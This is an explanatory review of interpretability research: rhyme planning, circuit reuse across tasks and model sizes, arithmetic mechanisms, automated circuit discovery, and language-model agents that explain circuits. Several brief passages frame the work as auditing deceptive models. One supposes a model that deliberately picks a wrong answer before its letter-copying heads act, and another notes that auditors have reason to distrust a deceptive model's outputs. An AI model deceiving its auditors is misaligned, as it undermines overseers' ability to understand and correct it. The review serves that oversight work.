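Outside researchers could not check the rhyme result directly, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. Maar, Paperno and colleagues make this criticism in *What's the plan?* (2026) and also object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples. They and others have looked for similar planning in open models. In 2025, Anthropic released software for building attribution graphs of such models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*).

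Simple planning seems to grow with scale. Hanna and Ameisen ran their "a" or "an" test on five Qwen-3 models. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and the models in between improved steadily with size. Those mid-sized models had some of the same planning features, and in cases where the models had failed, multiplying the features' activations by five made the correct "an" much more likely. On a similar task, models smaller than 14 billion parameters could work out that the answer was 1 but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

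Results for couplets are more mixed. In the Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found that features at the end of the first line represent the sound to rhyme with. Near the end of the second line, the model attends back to these features and chooses a word. Steering them made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme did not make that rhyme any easier to reach, so there was little sign that they had built the line around its ending.

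Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models using the average difference between activations on first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the middle of the second line led up to its ending, the researchers deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than chance. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally showed stronger signs of planning.

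These findings are easier to reconcile if many models plan a phrase ahead but not a whole line. The words "bathed in a golden" make "light" likely even if the model settled on that ending only a few words earlier. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in larger models that seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

It is also unclear where the plan is in the models Maar tested. Steering the last word of the first line worked in all of them, but this might only change which word the model represents as the one to rhyme with. Steering the newline, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan was, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families. For each model, they patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme and measured how often the second line switched to that rhyme.

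| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. Five of its attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. The study used just five pairs of prompts, but the gap between this model and the others is very large. Size alone cannot explain the gap, since the Llama model is more than twice as big.

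Probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of every family, and the signal grew with model size. But patching showed that most of these models did not use that information.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for planning at the newline in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. In one model, injecting a word's feature there made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, but did not redirect the rhyme. The measured effect can depend on which feature is chosen. In one setup, using a different feature for the injected word changed the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. Jacopin therefore also ran a test that does not require choosing a feature, replacing the newline's entire state in Gemma 2 2B. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the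 replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin interprets the results as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not refuting it.

An auditor who expected Llama 3.1 70B to plan its rhymes at the newline, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, would find a readable signal about the rhyme there. Suppressing that signal would probably do very little, because Llama takes the rhyme from the word before the newline.

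## Do findings carry over to other tasks and larger models?

Explaining one behavior takes so much work that auditors could rely on the approach only if each explanation made the next one easier. A component might do the same job in another task, so researchers would only have to label it once. Another model might use the same algorithm, even if different components carry it out. The same experimental methods might also work on a new model, even if the findings are all different. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, and the results differ considerably from one to another.

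### The same heads on a different task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the name-choosing task with one about colored objects. A typical prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what color the pencil is. GPT-2 small did badly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium, after confirming that it has a name-choosing circuit much like the smaller model's.

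Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most to either task, 25 mattered to both. In each task, early heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and mover heads copy an answer to the output. Between these steps, one task uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the other uses "content gatherer" heads to steer them towards the color of the object in the question. When the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the same as guessing among the three colors.

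The inhibition heads were also active in the color task, but they spread their attention over all the colors, which didn't help. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colors but was right only 49.6 percent of the time. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, with no new mistakes.

This intervention isn't a practical repair, because the researchers had to know the right answer to identify the wrong colors for the heads. The negative head's contribution is unsurprising, since it directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. When the researchers changed only those heads, accuracy rose to 81.5 percent and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors, as the explanation of the name task predicts.

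The overlap of 25 heads is weaker evidence than this experiment. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLP layers for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one circuit-finding method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped largely because they contained the same MLP layers, which seem to matter for almost everything.

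Heads and layers recurred but revealed little about the task. Individual neurons were more informative, since removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's. But they rarely recurred, and those that did so in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for a typical prompt.

Merullo's result is less exposed to this criticism because the overlap counted only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also point out that, in GPT-2 small, the circuit for choosing a year later than a given one shares essentially no heads with the name-choosing circuit. Still, the name and color tasks both require the model to copy a word from the prompt, so it is not very surprising that they share copying heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its own experiments, since two tasks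 with yes-or-no answers may share components that produce the answer even if the model weighs the evidence differently.

Circuits can also fail to transfer between versions of what looks like one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants that differed in complexity, syntax or subject. On one variant, its own circuit recovered 93 percent of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's performance, while another variant's circuit recovered 39 percent. Nearly half of the most important connections in either circuit were in both. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also reports circuits that looked similar but did poorly on each other's tasks. Researchers should therefore test a circuit on the new task before claiming that it transfers, since counting shared parts is not enough.

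### The same algorithm in other models

Attention heads can change roles during training while the model's algorithm stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied four simple tasks in Pythia, a family of models with 154 published training snapshots per model. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady.

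To check whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers measured how much each step in the name-choosing task depended on the expected type of head. For example, they disrupted what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers and compared the effect with that of disrupting everything the name movers receive from earlier heads. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50 percent of the effect. This held throughout training once the circuit had formed, and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The main steps did carry over, although other mechanisms could also contribute substantially.

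Some details did not carry over. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate token heads, although the larger models' circuits did. Copy suppression heads lower the right name's logit in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they lower the wrong name's logit, which helps the model choose the right name. An auditor who assumed that these heads always work against the right answer would get the sign of their effect in Pythia wrong.

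Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, so researchers have more components to check even when the algorithm is familiar. Tigges and colleagues also warn that they chose tasks simple enough for small models, and that all their models came from one family with the same training setup. Harder tasks may allow more algorithms, so two models may be less likely to learn the same one.

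### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies the standard methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model that has 5,120 attention heads and is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. The paper studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it gets from the text of the right answer to the letter beside it.

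Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not answer multiple-choice questions by letter. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the full model did so 68 percent of the time. The smaller version did slightly better when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers, which suggests that it could identify some correct answers but could not match them to letters. Studying only the smaller version would therefore not have revealed the circuit that the full model uses to choose letters.

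The methods for locating components worked well at this size. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80 percent of the total direct support for the right letter, and patching all of them together recovered most of the model's performance. Some of these heads, called correct letter heads, attended to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output. Others always attended to the same letter or divided their attention among all four.

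Explaining what the correct letter heads represent was harder. The researchers could reduce the information that guides these heads' attention to three dimensions without harming performance. They guessed that these dimensions stand for an answer's position in the list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work with any labels.

The explanation still held when the researchers changed the punctuation between answers and when they removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently represent a mixture of position and specific letters. Lieberum and colleagues expect such details to matter for unusual inputs, such as a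 list labeled 1, 2, C, D.

The study also did not cover how Chinchilla works out which answer is right. This is a large gap for an auditor, because a model could deliberately choose a wrong answer before the correct letter heads act, and those heads would then copy the wrong letter as usual.

Few researchers have since looked for circuits in models this large. Shao, Cohen and colleagues note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) that most work on finding circuits still uses models with around 8 billion parameters or fewer.

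### Three accounts of arithmetic

Arithmetic is a harder test of whether algorithms carry over. Researchers already had a detailed explanation of how a tiny network does modular addition, but language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, alongside everything else, and might do it quite differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock algorithm in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, using sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the activations for a number a lie close to a shape they call a generalized helix:

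h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The circle with T = 10 represents the number's last digit, while the term a and the circle with T = 100 represent its size. To add 38 and 45, a model could add their angles on each circle. On the T = 10 circle, 8 + 5 = 13 lands on 3, and on the T = 100 circle, the sum lands on 83.

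The researchers tested the helix by patching it into GPT-J, one of the three models, in place of the real activation. The table shows the largest increase in the right answer's logit across layers. For comparison, the last column uses a generic summary of the activations with as many dimensions as the helix.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Generic summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
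| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix works well for addition and subtraction but does not capture something GPT-J uses in the other three tasks. For addition, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not establish how the MLP layers combine the helices, the central step of the clock algorithm.

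Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons and concluded that language models use a "bag of heuristics". When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those of numbers between 130 and 165, 158 would be the only number boosted by all three.

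About 200 neurons in each of the model's last 16 layers were enough for accurate answers, and 91 percent of these neurons matched a rule the researchers could name. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. The loss was partial because other rules still supported the right answer. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

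Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked where and when the calculation happens. They gave Llama 3 8B problems with three numbers, such as 42 + 20 − 15, and removed as much communication between tokens as they could. For the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over other problems of the same form. This kept the token's own value and the problem's general form but removed information about the other numbers. They then let only the last token receive information from the others, and only in the next two layers. The restricted model still solved 99.5 percent of the A + B + C problems that the full model got right. Five of the 64 heads in those two layers were enough to keep accuracy above 95 percent.

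These accounts agree on the order of events. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer at Llama 3 8B's last token only from layer 16 onward, about where Mamidanna and colleagues found that the transfer of numbers ends. In GPT-J, Mamidanna and colleagues found that the transfer happens in layers 9 to 16, roughly the same layers where Kantamneni and Tegmark found the heads that carry the helices.

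The dispute is over whether the later layers run one algorithm or many separate rules. It arises partly because Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled what enters the neurons, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons' responses. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 repeats its response every ten numbers, so it could be using the helix's ten-number circle and implementing a heuristic at the same time.

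The evidence does not show that the neurons together perform exact trigonometry. In GPT-J, the helix-based description of neurons' inputs gave roughly 75 percent of the performance of the real inputs. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses. The heuristics account is also incomplete, because knowing which rules apply is not enough to predict when the model will fail. When Llama 3 8B made mistakes, no fewer neurons applied to the problem, but together they supported the right answer slightly less.

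### From symbols to words and code

Mamidanna and colleagues also tried their stripped-down version of Llama 3 8B on sums in other formats. The last column shows how many of the full model's correct answers it kept.

| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| "A + B =" | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Story about two people's cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
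| Short Python program | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The full model handles all four formats easily, but the circuit is almost useless for the last two. The researchers suggest that the circuit lacks components for understanding stories and code. This seems plausible because the model may need to identify what the numbers refer to before adding them, and the circuit prevents tokens from sharing that information in the early layers.

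The calculation itself may still be similar across formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that symbols, code and word problems share a small core of the most important neurons, and that neurons tend to be more specific to one format the less important they are. A model could therefore use many of the same neurons to add in each format but different components to bring them the numbers.

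*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic written in digits and in words. Typical accuracy was 87.4 percent with digits, 36.4 percent in English and 6.8 percent in Italian. Models whose English circuits overlapped more with their digit circuits were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian. Better models might have both higher accuracy and more overlap, so these correlations do not prove that sharing a circuit causes success. Overlap might still help researchers guess where a known mechanism will apply.

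Pythia and GPT-J also showed the same broad order of events, though less cleanly. Their stripped-down versions kept only 62 and 65 percent of correct answers for A + B, and the last token took seven or eight layers to collect the numbers instead of two.

### Reasoning and mixture-of-experts models

There is less evidence about complex reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared activations across language models, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.875 in the layers before the models settle on an answer but only 0.274 in the layers afterward. The paper concludes that findings about reasoning circuits in late layers are unlikely to transfer.

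That conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement, because two models can arrange their activations differently and still follow the same steps. For example, Tigges and colleagues found name movers, which perform the last step of the name-choosing task, across the Pythia models whose circuits they examined. The low score is a good reason to doubt that reasoning circuits will transfer, but only experiments on particular circuits can show whether they do.

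Mixture-of-experts models add a different difficulty, because the components available to a circuit can change from one token to the next. A layer of such a model has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) shows in theory how these models can store facts in sparse, task-specific circuits. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studies how individual neurons specialize in different subjects. Both papers are about how computation divides up inside such models, and neither shows that circuits from ordinary models carry over to them. Merullo, Tigges, Lieberum and their colleagues all studied models without experts.

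### What saves work on the next case

Methods for locating components carry over most easily. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes running one automated method, without adjusting it for each family, on models from six families with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run took 86 to 366 seconds and produced a list of components, which someone would still have to explain.

Researchers can sometimes predict that list from a smaller model. Shao and colleagues scored how much each component of a small model matters to a task, then learned a matrix W that converts these scores into scores for a larger model:

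scores in the larger model = scores in the small model × W

The researchers trained W so that keeping the high-scoring components preserved the larger model's output, then tested it on a task they had left out of training. The circuits predicted for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from a 1-billion-parameter one averaged 0.44 on a summary measure of faithfulness, compared with 0.25 for a random W and 0.38 for a standard method applied directly to the larger model. The 0.38 score also suggests that the standard method is not a very demanding benchmark. The predictions were worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen 2.5 models. Training W also requires running the larger model on several tasks, so it is worthwhile only for someone who wants many circuits.

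*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found that 200 circuits for individual facts in GPT-2 Large overlapped more than random sets of components would, and it suggests saving circuits as starting points for finding new ones. But Li and Subramani's results show that even unrelated tasks can have heavily overlapping circuits, so this overlap is weak evidence that a circuit can be reused. A saved circuit might speed up the search, but researchers would still need to check that it can perform the new task.

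Familiar algorithms save the most work because they help with explanation, the step that takes the most human effort. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew to look for circles because of the earlier work on modular addition. Tigges and colleagues could check each new model for known steps, and Merullo and colleagues used the name-choosing circuit to decide which heads to change in the color task. Each team still had to test the hypothesis it took from the earlier explanation.

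If researchers explained how a small model deceives people, auditors of a larger model would know which steps to look for but would still have to find the attention heads that carry them out.

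## Can software find and explain circuits without researchers?

A complete study of a circuit has to localize it, explain what its components compute, and test that explanation by experiment. Software now largely automates the first step. Researchers used to do the other two by hand but have begun to give them to agents, which are language models that write and run code, read the results and decide what to try next. These agents are better at proposing explanations than at testing them.

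### Pruning one connection at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that researchers who found circuits by hand followed a similar routine. They chose a behavior and a set of prompts, decided what to count as a component, and then patched away connections until only the necessary ones remained. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the patching. It needs prompts that elicit the behavior, a corrupted version of each prompt that does not, and a threshold τ.

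1. Start with the whole model G as the candidate circuit H, and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first node and remove one of the connections into it. Removing a connection means replacing what it carries with what it carries on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence D between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, with and without the connection.
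4. If D(without) − D(with) < τ, leave the connection out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for every other connection into that node, then move on to the next node.

For example, suppose τ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.020. Removing one connection raises it to 0.023, an increase of 0.003, so that connection is removed. Removing the next would raise it to 0.060, an increase of 0.037, so that one is kept. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so many small increases can add up.

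One test of ACDC was the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. An earlier study had found all 68 by hand, and they included all five types of component in the published circuit.

ACDC did less well on the name-choosing task. When Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by logit difference, it missed the negative name mover heads, because these heads lower the right answer's logit and removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. The results also depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm visited the connections. Conmy and colleagues add that the published circuits are an imperfect standard for judging ACDC, since the people who found them probably included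 some unnecessary connections and missed some important ones.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as an activation changes. If a connection carries z on the original prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, then

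change in score ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂score/∂z

The gradient comes from the original prompt, so the estimate assumes that the score changes at the same rate all the way from z to z′. If the rate changes, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the score is 4 times z until z reaches 1, and stays at 4 after that. If z is 3 and z′ is 0, patching the connection lowers the score from 4 to 0. But the score is flat at z = 3, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimated effect is also 0.

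A variant, EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over the path between z′ and z. In this example, the gradient is 4 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 4/3. Multiplying by −3 gives −4, the right answer. *CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as the default method.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits of equal size in small language models and found that EAP-IG, the faster method, can produce less faithful circuits than ACDC. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 percent of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2 to 15 percent. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to be comparably faithful.

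### Standings on the localization benchmark

Researchers compare these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of an open competition on it. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model. One of the two scores, CMD, is the area between the circuits' faithfulness and perfect faithfulness:

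CMD = ∫ |1 − faithfulness(k)| dk

where k is the fraction of the model that the circuit keeps. A perfect method would score 0. The table shows scores for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
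| EAP-IG (averaging over inputs) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG with unstable connections removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not entered |

The methods have almost no room left to improve on the names and arithmetic tasks, but they do worse on the science questions, which are closer to what an auditor would study. The last method in the table, a competition entry that discards connections whose estimated effect keeps changing sign, did well on names but badly on multiple choice in Llama. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples and 50 questions in each test set, so its scores may be noisy.

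A method can also get a good CMD score even if its small circuits are poor. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, point out that the score gives the same weight to circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the components as to those with 50 to 51 percent, although nearly any ranking recovers the behavior at the larger size. This may be why EAP-IG scores so well on the benchmark even though its small circuits did so badly compared with ACDC's.

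They also address the problem of backup heads. When they patched the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 0.14, because the backup heads compensated. Patching the backup heads lowered it by 0.74, so a method that scores components this way would rank them above the name movers. When the researchers also held later components at their original values to prevent compensation, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

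Their method, JuntaLearner, applies this idea to sets of attention heads. It draws random sets, patches each one while holding some later components fixed, and makes heads from the most influential sets more likely to appear in the next draw. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink. On MIB's public test questions, JuntaLearner had a better CMD score than Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits also did more damage to the target task, relative to other tasks, than removing Matryoshka Attribution's circuits did.

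### Does finding one circuit help with the next?

All these methods start from scratch for each behavior. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single neural network, called a policy, to prune GPT-2 small for many behaviors. The policy starts with 3,000 connections that EAP-IG has already selected. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut everything leaving one component, or stop. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each increase in

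w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of connections left, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target faithfulness. The weight λ is large compared with w, so the policy gains by cutting connections only while the circuit stays close to the target.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviors: four variants each of choosing a name, the greater-than task and completing code documentation. Without further training, it then found circuits for seven new behaviors, with faithfulness between 0.83 and nearly 1. For the six behaviors with published circuits, the policy recovered most or all of the known components. A little extra training on each new behavior generally made the circuits smaller and more faithful. The earlier training helped, since policies that started from scratch kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many connections even after training for more than twice as long.

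However, it did not save work overall. The table shows how many connections each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. The last two behaviors were new to the policy, which received the extra training on them.

| Behavior | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

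ACDC ran the model between 3,400 and 20,000 times per behavior. The trained policy needs about 2,500 runs, but the extra training adds roughly 40,000 for each new behavior, and the original training took about 600,000. Without the extra training, the policy uses an average of about 5,800 fewer runs per behavior than ACDC, so it would take roughly a hundred behaviors to make up for the original training, and the circuits would usually be larger. With the extra training, the policy needs more runs per behavior than ACDC, so it would never make up for the original training. Khadka does not claim that the method reduces total computation and presents the result as evidence that a network can learn to find circuits.

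A second attempt at reuse had a similar outcome. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on small transformers with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. For the median transformer, it ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it 94.6 percent of the time. Another method they adapted, which starts from scratch on each transformer, scored 95.0 percent. Training a reusable network this way requires knowing the correct circuits in advance, and nobody knows them for ordinary language models.

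### An agent that explains components

Once software has found a circuit, someone has to work out what its parts do. *S³martCirc* (2026) combines finding a circuit with explaining it, because knowing what a component does can help decide whether it belongs in the circuit. In most research on agents, the agents instead receive a finished circuit and are asked to explain it.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 components. The circuits come from transformers that other researchers built to run known programs and then retrained to make their weights more realistic. The program therefore gives the correct explanation of each component. One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. In its circuit, an MLP layer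 marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

Their agent, HyVE, takes one component at a time:

1. **Observe.** The agent plans what to measure, writes and runs the code, and summarizes the results. In the "x" network, it found that the MLP layer's output had a different size for "x" than for other letters.
2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes a role for the component, in this case detecting whether a letter is "x".
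3. **Validate.** It designs an intervention that could refute the hypothesis, runs it and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Here, it swapped the layer's activations between "x" and other letters, and the output changed as if the letters themselves had switched.

If the evidence refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to a limit of three per component. It then assigns each component one of five general labels, writes a description of its role, and infers what the whole network does. Khan and colleagues tested HyVE with four language models.

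| Model | Correct labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Networks' tasks identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest part, since an agent that always chose the most common one would be right 44 percent of the time. The description scores better measure how well the agents understood each component, and the best is only 0.59.

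These circuits are also very small, averaging 1.94 components with a maximum of 10, and larger circuits are harder to label without error. If an agent labeled each component correctly 79 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a two-component circuit entirely right 62 percent of the time. It would get a 26-component circuit, like the one for choosing names in GPT-2 small, entirely right only about 0.2 percent of the time. To get all 26 right three-quarters of the time, it would need to be about 99 percent accurate on each.

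### Where the agent fails

The agent usually proposes sensible hypotheses. In a sample of 17 components, human reviewers rated how well each hypothesis followed from the observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. Hypotheses from the three proprietary models averaged 1.94.

Most failures came during validation. Reviewers used the same scale to rate whether the planned experiments would test the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. In one case, the agent hypothesized that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to disrupt the layer at the positions of spam words and check whether performance fell. Performance would fall whether or not the layer combined anything, so the experiment could not test that part of the hypothesis.

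GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed. Common errors included using arrays of the wrong shape and miscounting positions because of the special token at the start of the text. Claude wrote reliable code but designed weaker experiments.

Agents can identify most of the tasks without any causal test. When the researchers removed the validation step, Claude still identified 65 percent of the tasks, down from 75, and Gemini identified 69 percent, down from 83. The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from examples of inputs and outputs without loading the network.

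This would be a serious problem in an audit, because auditors have reason to distrust a deceptive model's outputs, and an explanation that an agent inferred from those outputs would add no new evidence.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on the circuit that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. They picked ten components, including some that seemed important but had little causal effect, and three people rated the agent's descriptions.

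| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's result is impressive for a circuit in a real model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark but came last on this circuit, mainly because it treated components whose activity correlated with the answer as causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that scores on constructed networks may not predict how well an agent will do on real ones.

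### Why matching published explanations is a weak test

Haklay and colleagues tested an agent on six circuits that researchers had already explained. Each circuit had between 8 and 64 attention heads. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and could patch activations, inspect attention patterns and convert intermediate activations into predicted words. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. The team then used GPT-5 to judge which published explanations each of the agent's explanations matched.

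The agent did fairly well, but no better than a much simpler system that gave the same model a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one attempt. One possible reason is that choosing experiments doesn't help much on circuits like these. Haklay and colleagues suggest another, that the scoring doesn't measure how the agent reached its conclusions. The agent got no credit for testing its ideas on new kinds of sentences, which the simpler system could not do. In the name-choosing task, for instance, the agent replaced giving with talking to see whether a head's behavior depended on the verb.

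The agent may also have memorized some of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the name-choosing circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what they do. During the experiments, it had not mentioned recognizing the task, and its explanations mostly did not use the published terms. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized this circuit.

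To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed the results with scrambled versions of themselves:

result = (1 − α) × real + α × scrambled

Performance dropped sharply once the noise level α exceeded 0.7. Noise would have made little difference if Claude had only been reciting the published answers, so Claude was using the data. Below 0.7, performance barely changed, either because Claude could still see the pattern through the noise or because it remembered the answer.

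The published explanations can be wrong too. Besides questioning the "previous token head" in Pythia-160M, the agent disagreed with a study of how a model tracks which object is in which box. That study assigned a large group of heads the same role, but several of them did not consistently behave as described. Scoring agents against published labels would penalize them for noticing this.

### Swapping components

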